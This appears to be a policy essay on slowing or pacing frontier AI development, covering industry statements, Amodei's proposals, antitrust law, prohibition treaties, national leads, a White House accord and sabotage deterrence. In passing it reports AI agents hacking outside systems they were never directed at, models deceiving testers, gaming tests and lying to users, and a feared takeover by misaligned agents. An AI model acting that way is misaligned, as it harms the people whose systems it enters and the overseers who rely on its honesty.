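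The statement's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down at that point, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They also did not propose a speed limit, a trigger for slowing down, or who would make that decision. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement without committing to slow down. OpenAI wrote only that progress might one day become so fast that the world would have to pace it.

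By the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the open letter, according to Mowshowitz's rough count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the wording was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was vague about the dangers, but thought this was deliberate and right because it let people sign even if they disagreed about those dangers.

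In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, just as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. But AI had since begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown agents attacking targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, if equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought that if a slowdown gave researchers even an extra year or two, they could make a serious failure much less likely.

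His plan had three steps, which could overlap:

- Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff, ongoing access like an employee's. Some banks already have government supervisors working inside them in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
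- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

He wanted companies to take enough time to align and secure their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he was not proposing to halt training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together. That interest doesn't make the plan bad, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

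In November Amodei proposed that the law should set them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, and could block internal training as well as release.
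- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.
- If a model passed set levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security, the developer could not go on training or deploying it.

Amodei also wants US states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

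The waiting period is the most novel of these ideas. It would interrupt the loop of recursive self-improvement while still letting the company use the new model for safety research. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short.

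Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits.

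The commitments and proposals differ a good deal in whom they would bind and what would cause a slowdown:

| Commitment or proposal | Who would be bound | What would trigger a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI, by its own promise | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI |
| Frontier safety policies | Each developer, by its own rules | A model reaches a dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready |
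| Hassabis, July 2026 | Volunteers at first, later anyone deploying a frontier model in the United States | Testing before release uncovers major risks |
| Employee statement, July 2026 | Nobody | Left open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Anthropic, on embedded evaluators; others only if they agree or governments require it | Limits still to be agreed |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Companies at or near the frontier, by law | A failed test, a major advance that starts the waiting period, or ability outrunning safety |

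### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

If two bakeries agree to bake less bread, customers pay more. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to stop such deals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually condemn price-fixing and agreements to limit output without hearing a justification, because these are so likely to be harmful. Felstead argues that a court could easily put a joint pause in AI development in this category, since competitors would be agreeing not to make or release products.

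The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and alerts the others, who pause work on similar models until adequate safeguards are in place. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides entirely for itself whether to pause, because then there is no agreement. A signed pact would be very risky. If each company instead made a separate contract with the same outside auditor, it would have a better legal defence, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Even OpenAI's charter could create legal risk, because although OpenAI may stop competing on its own, assisting a rival probably requires the rival's agreement.

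For a pause to be credible, developers need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, checks, and penalties for cheating. Those same features would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Developers could argue that safety justifies the restriction, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. A court might treat AI differently because its dangers are potentially catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. Few company lawyers would want to test this, since a losing defendant pays triple damages. In September, nine days after Amodei published his plan, news broke of a lawsuit accusing Anthropic,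 OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Felstead does not want a general exemption either, because companies could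 use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more joint safety work under existing antitrust rules than the debate suggests. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to agreements that limit what companies build and when they release it.

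Government could help with these in two main ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Such guidance would reassure companies somewhat, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Alternatively, Congress could require developers to stop when a model passes a specified threshold. Companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Amodei's November principles would work this way. His September plan relied more on agreement between companies, and he acknowledged that some of it was "legally challenging" without government support.

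## The case for stopping until the world agrees

Amodei starts from the belief that somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. Supporters of a prohibition reject that starting point: they would close Häggström's bridge instead of looking for a careful driver. In their view, a developer's first duty is not to build superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely and the public has agreed. They reason in four steps:

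1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.
2. A misaligned one could kill everyone or take control permanently, so people might never get to learn from the mistake.
3. No company may accept that risk on everyone else's behalf.
4. If one company stops, others will carry on, so all of them must stop under an agreement that covers every country.

### Why one failure might be final

The best-known defence of the first two steps is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their claim is limited to AI built with roughly today's techniques and understanding, a qualification the book's title leaves out.

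Four of Soares's colleagues give the reasons briefly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Training sets the numbers that determine it, and nobody can edit those numbers to give the model a chosen goal or read them to tell what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Developers already fail at easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers that the company tried to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tests and lie to users. Aircraft designers could learn from crashes because people survived to improve the next design. The harder problems with AI may appear only when a model is so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

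Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book makes an extraordinary claim but supports it with "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of extraordinary evidence. The objection has some force, since nobody has observed a superintelligence. Even a largely sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, would qualify the book's claim by adding "probably" before "dies".

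But the case for prohibition does not depend on near-certainty. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of extinction, which they say many experts accept. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI able to outperform people at every task. Amodei himself has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

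Amodei's answer is that careful work can bring the number down. Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* begins its history of such statements with this letter. No leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company four months later.

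A six-month pause expires even if no problems have been solved. The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, therefore set conditions for ending a ban instead of a date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

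The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the first to sign, along with five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signatories probably had different reasons, since the statement mentions lost jobs and lost freedoms as well as extinction.

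Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, because it would only require adequate safety measures before anyone builds something that its own makers say could end humanity. Häggström wants the same burden of proof, which the proposal would apply to a whole technology.

However, the statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or whose public has to agree. The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, while 5% supported the current, largely unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone who wants more regulation, or has no opinion, may not object to the race itself. The poll also surveyed only Americans, though most of the people who would bear the risk are not American.

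In September 2026, legislators in two countries tried to turn the idea into law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence in the US and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The US government would also have to seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

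Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI defines it as any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that on the day he announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Under the bill's definition, a court could decide that the ban covers technology already on sale.

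The campaign group ControlAI drafted a British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. It instead defines the danger by whether an AI system could evade or disable the human authorities responsible for national security. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* gives neither bill much chance of passing. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's head, Miotti (2026), urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

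### What a treaty would prohibit

National bans would not satisfy the fourth step, so Scher and colleagues drafted a full international treaty. Its main limit is on training compute, measured by the number of operations, or individual calculations, that chips perform. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
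|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ceiling is below what leading developers were already using in 2025. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 that year, would need roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners of larger clusters would have to move them into declared facilities, where inspectors could check their use. People could go on using existing models, including those behind ChatGPT.

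Limiting compute alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it, reducing the amount needed about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft therefore also restricts research on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

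Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for doing so. The act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it.

These limits would mean giving up substantial benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of a ban reply that narrow AI tools can deliver many of the benefits. This is only partly convincing, because Amodei hopes for general systems that can reason like good scientists, which the draft would stop developers from improving.

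Whether a long ban is justified depends heavily on the size of the risk, as a crude calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths, and a ban would remove a 10% chance of extinction. That chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people alive now, or about 27 years' worth of the deaths AI would have prevented. With a 2% chance, the most that Aaronson would accept, the figure is about five years. Scher and colleagues think the ban might have to last decades. On these assumptions, someone who accepts their 10% could justify a ban that long, but someone who believes the risk is 2% would also have to count future generations to justify it.

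### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body would run the inspections and update the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. Other states would have a reason to join because only members could buy AI chips or own large clusters of them. States that stayed out and built anyway would face sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage those states' computers, seize their chips or bomb their data centres. A member that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

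An obvious worry about stopping is that a developer who cheats could overtake those who comply. Scher and colleagues accept that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, a developer in a third country might catch up in a couple of years.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, that no government that understood the danger would cheat, because winning the AI race would mean death. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of the world, has never used them. They think people who expect cheating are picturing a leader who believes AI offers a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that such a leader might take the risk.

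That concession matters because a leader who would gamble at a 5% risk would probably also gamble at 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues use. Leaders who come to share the book's near-certainty would have little reason to cheat, but if they put the risk at 10%, the treaty would depend much more on inspections and threats. Those did not stop North Korea from getting a nuclear bomb.

Enforcement on this scale would also concentrate power. The United States and China would decide what AI research the rest of the world could do, and could interview and monitor the researchers. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. Because the council acts by consensus, either country could probably block any finding against itself, including a finding that one of its attacks was unjustified.

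Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, they think between one and ten people might control it, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. This comparison is fair for anyone who thinks a company might succeed. Someone who expects every attempt to end in extinction has a simpler reason to accept the council, because some people would survive even under a bad government.

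### The way out, and what the time is for

Amodei wants a slowdown, but writes that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Advocates of a ban lasting decades also have to explain what people would do with the time.

Scher and colleagues would use the halt mainly for alignment research, and also to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and agree on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse. A single, globally monitored project would then build superintelligence cautiously.

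If the worst problems appear only in very capable models, researchers following this plan could study weaker ones for twenty years without finding them. The treaty's exceptions for safety evaluations would help a little. The final project would still be taking a risk, but probably a much smaller one, and it would have no competitors.

Some researchers would rather have AI do the alignment work, in which case a short pause might be enough. Anthropic's agents have outperformed two human researchers on one alignment problem. Scher and colleagues say this approach might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

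The draft is also weak on public consent. It is meant to implement the October 2025 statement, which made public support a condition for lifting the ban. The treaty would have no end date, and the council could change it by agreement among its members. A council of two could therefore end the prohibition without consulting anyone else, and either member could keep it in force indefinitely. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

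Part of the draft is already out of date. It assumed that people could safely keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do a large share of AI research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point has arrived or is close. A treaty signed now would have to be more intrusive than the draft, which supports their argument for acting early but makes agreement harder to reach.

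Pacing, a milder alternative to stopping, would let development continue under limits. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as The Decoder reported.

### What employees could do in the meantime

No government has agreed to such a treaty, but the third step of the argument already applies. If a company may not impose this risk on everyone, its engineers may not help it do so. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But "Pacing the Frontier" did not call for any engineer to stop work.

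An engineer who accepts the argument for stopping could refuse to make general models more capable while still working on security or medical tools. The draft treaty makes roughly the same distinction between restricted and permitted research. The usual excuse for not refusing is that someone else would do the job, perhaps less carefully, which is Amodei's argument for building at the frontier applied to one person. This argument is weaker when few other people could do the job. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with an enormous computing budget.

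Resignation is a clearer protest. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not going to build an atomic bomb. The project went on to build the American bomb without him. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and people listened, but Google kept developing it. Someone who resigns also stops seeing what the company is doing, which is a loss if outsiders depend on insiders for warnings.

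A conditional pledge is meant to keep researchers from having to stop alone. A researcher might promise to stop work on more capable models once two-thirds of the senior researchers at every frontier company, including the Chinese ones, have promised the same. Until then the researcher gives up little and no rival gains an advantage. Biologists did something similar in 1975, when they agreed at a conference at Asilomar in California on voluntary guidelines that ruled out the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But they had much less money at stake and no rival superpower to worry about. AI researchers would also need a way to verify that colleagues in Beijing had stopped.

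Any such pledge would work best if made soon, because researchers can slow a company down only while it needs them. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

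## The case for keeping a national or democratic lead

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would work only if China signed it and kept to it. Many people in American politics and industry expect it to do neither, so they argue that if someone is going to build superintelligence, the responsible course is to make sure that the right country, or group of countries, builds it first.

The argument starts from how much power AI could give a state. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data centre doing the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and drone production. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A dictator with such AI could also watch every citizen and command drones that never refuse an order, so his subjects might never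 get rid of him. Voters in a democracy can at least remove a government that misuses the technology.

That is a reason to want democracies ahead of dictatorships, but supporters need a further argument, about time, to show that the leader would build AI more safely.

### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current level. A developer can stop to fix a safety problem and still be in front only if its lead is longer than the pause.

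Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead of their nearest foreign rival when their latest model begins to deceive its testers. They can spend six months finding out why, retraining the model and letting outsiders check the result, and still be six months ahead. Now suppose their lead is only three months, because spies copied the model's weights or the rival narrowed the gap by training its own model on the American model's answers. The same safety work would be just as necessary, but it would put the rival three months ahead, perhaps with a model that has the same fault.

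Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping does:

| Lead at the start | After a six-month halt | After six months at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| 9 months | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 3 months ahead |
| 3 months | 3 months behind | Level |

These figures hold only if the rival keeps the same pace whatever the leader does. Followers learn partly by copying the leader, so if the leader stopped, they would slow down too, and the lead would last somewhat longer.

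A leader can also misjudge how far ahead it is. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, helped by designs that spies had taken from the American project.

### Chips and weights

Export controls are meant to lengthen the lead by slowing the rival. A developer that cannot buy the best chips needs more of the weaker ones, and more electricity and time, for the same training run. Controls on chip-making tools also matter, because a country with the tools could eventually make its own chips. Amodei calls the existing American controls a major contributor to the US lead. He wants Congress to tighten them and allied countries to adopt similar ones. His company, Anthropic, would benefit commercially, because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. The controls also give China a strong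 reason to build its own chip industry, so their effect may fade.

Theft of a model's weights would quickly erase much of the lead, because the thief would get a finished model without having to train it. The thief would still need chips to run the model, so export controls would limit how many copies could work at once. Few companies could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service on their own. Amodei wants developers to meet strong security standards, pay people to try to break in, and work with the government against the most capable attackers.

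This kind of security would also help almost any other plan. Even a developer that stopped work altogether, as Scher and colleagues want, would achieve little if someone had stolen its latest model and kept developing it.

### Who should lead, and what the lead is for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of the argument in his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to be able to automate AI research by about 2027, and did not believe start-ups could protect it from Chinese spies. He therefore predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project. He argued that with a healthy lead, the government could use some months of it to get alignment right and could offer China a settlement from a position of strength, but that it would have little room to do either if the lead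 were only a month or two.

His forecast about automated research looks accurate so far, given what METR found at Anthropic. But no government project has appeared, and the Trump administration has mostly tried to help private companies move faster.

That approach dates from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), in which Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its opening, quoted by Asia Times, compares the contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Under the innovation pillar, federal agencies were to look for regulations to repeal and consider withholding AI funding from states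 with burdensome rules.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also includes some safety research. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and recommends that the Pentagon's research agency lead a programme on understanding and controlling them. The stated reason is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead makes room for safety work, whereas the plan's safety research mostly helps the United States use its lead.

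The plan also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, because these could become the standard in business and research worldwide. This makes sense if a lead means influence, but releasing the weights shortens a lead measured in months, since Chinese developers can download them too.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar" and still his adviser, has made the case for dominance most bluntly. In January he warned that too much pessimism could lose America the race, as Bove reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (2026). In June he said that requiring approval for AI, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, could hand China the technology. He said "every month counts" because the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China," according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

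If Sacks's estimate is right, a six-month halt would use up most or all of the American lead. He doesn't think a halt is needed, because he sees very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe, though he did describe Anthropic's Mythos model as being "at the level of a cyber weapon". His position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that a lead leaves time for safety work, since no month can be spared for alignment if every month counts. He spoke a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which is the sort of evidence he said he was open to.

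Amodei would give the lead to a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chip-making tools freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, and spread the economic benefits among themselves and to developing countries. In return, each would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Every member would stay sovereign, and less democratic countries could join once they met the standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. He explicitly says the aim is not to spread American technology around the world, a goal that was a large part of the Action Plan.

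The coalition has two advantages over dominance by one country. More of the people exposed to the risk would have a say, and outsiders would gain something by accepting the terms. But until they joined, outsiders would bear the risk with no vote and only a limited share of the benefits, which fails Hansson's test of fairness. Amodei also doesn't explain who would judge whether a member still qualified. That could matter even for the United States, because a democratic lead is worth much less if the leader stops being democratic. Anthropic's essay warns that democratic governments might turn AI against their own citizens, and Amodei wants laws against using fully autonomous weapons on Americans and against buying their personal data for mass surveillance.

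### The White House Accord

After the summer's break-ins, the Trump administration had to show that its approach could deal with safety as well as speed. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, is a set of voluntary safety commitments, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies agreed to set up:

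1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as after release. These cover hacking and biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from getting into outside systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
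4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might one day make sense.

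At first the accord had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board reviews by that date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

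Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Sacks argues that this is better than waiting for an international agreement. He has a point about speed, since a treaty could take years and the accord should produce auditors within about three months. But companies can hire auditors while governments negotiate. The accord also has no Chinese signatories, and none of its four layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

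On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This shows why self-policing is difficult, since an internal safety team is of little use if managers can ignore it. The fourth layer could help by having the team also report to the board, but only if the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

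### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that seemed about to win the race to build powerful AI would frighten its rivals, even if it meant well. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared being subjugated. On this view, a long lead might give the leading country more time to work on safety, but it might also provoke an attack.

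*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) tries to turn that fear into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper considers a state that is close to building superintelligence. If the state kept control of the system, it could overpower its rivals, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either way, the paper argues, its rivals have good reason to sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks. A state that expected this might not try for dominance at all.

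"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction. Under MAIM, a country could still compete in AI, but an open attempt to win outright, such as Aschenbrenner's government project, would risk sabotage by its rivals.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power can wait until someone attacks and then retaliate, because some of its missiles would survive. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, since afterwards it may be too late. This gives states a reason to strike early, perhaps on poor information. Spies can see a large data centre being built, but would find it much harder to tell whether the AI agents inside were about to make a breakthrough. The two sides might also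 disagree about which advance would justify an attack.

Sabotage may not work for long either. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran replaced them. An AI developer could keep copies of its model weights in several places and resume work elsewhere. If cyberattacks failed, the attacker would have to give up or bomb data centres, which either superpower would probably treat as an act of war.

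Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue in reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. If so, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments would do better to prepare for those threats with stabilizing measures. This is a good argument for agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack, but a weaker one for expecting deterrence to hold, since states that understand a danger can still blunder into war.

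Amodei would presumably answer the danger of pre-emption by saying that the coalition is open to its rivals. That would reassure China only if it believed the democracies would still honor the offer once they had overwhelming power and nothing could force them to.

### Would anyone spend the lead?

Even a secure lead improves safety only if whoever holds it uses it to slow down. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort, but the project didn't slow down. By then there were other reasons to continue.

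The lead over China is also a national one, but individual companies decide whether to stop. If OpenAI is only a few weeks ahead of Anthropic, it can't pause for months to fix a dangerous model without losing its place, even if the United States is 12 months ahead of China. The companies would have to slow down together, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to arrange that themselves. Aschenbrenner's government project would remove the problem by putting the work under one authority. Amodei's proposed laws would bind all the leading American companies at once. The accord does neither. Someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety therefore has a strong reason to support the kind of binding rules that Sacks opposes.

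Those rules would use up the lead quickly. Six of the waiting periods that Amodei recommends would take 12 to 18 months, while Sacks estimates the American lead at six to nine months. Work with older models would offset some of the delay, but unless China slowed down too, the lead would probably last through only the first few waiting periods.

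## The case for shared international institutions

Amodei's coalition would give its members a vote, but most of the world would start outside it. Supporters of international institutions think that everyone who bears the risk should have some say. When one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, no Australian official had helped decide how to train or test the agent. A worse accident could harm people in every country, even if a few managers in one city had made all the decisions that led to it.

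Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a country's own rules may not protect even its own citizens, because people can use AI products from abroad, and accidents and attacks cross borders. Governments also worry that strict rules will put their companies behind foreign ones, so each may regulate less than it would if it could count on the others to regulate too.

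Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations. To benefit from AI, these countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to their own needs.

Sharing a danger does not always give people a right to share control over its source. The US Federal Reserve's interest rates affect borrowers in Brazil, but few people think Brazilians should sit on its board. Brazil has its own central bank and can recover from a bad American decision, whereas the world might not recover from a loss of control over AI. The case for shared control is therefore strongest for severe and irreversible dangers, and much weaker for questions such as how polite a chatbot should be.

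Ho and colleagues list eight jobs that international bodies might do, from safety research to controlling the supply of chips. The main designs differ most in how much power they would have:

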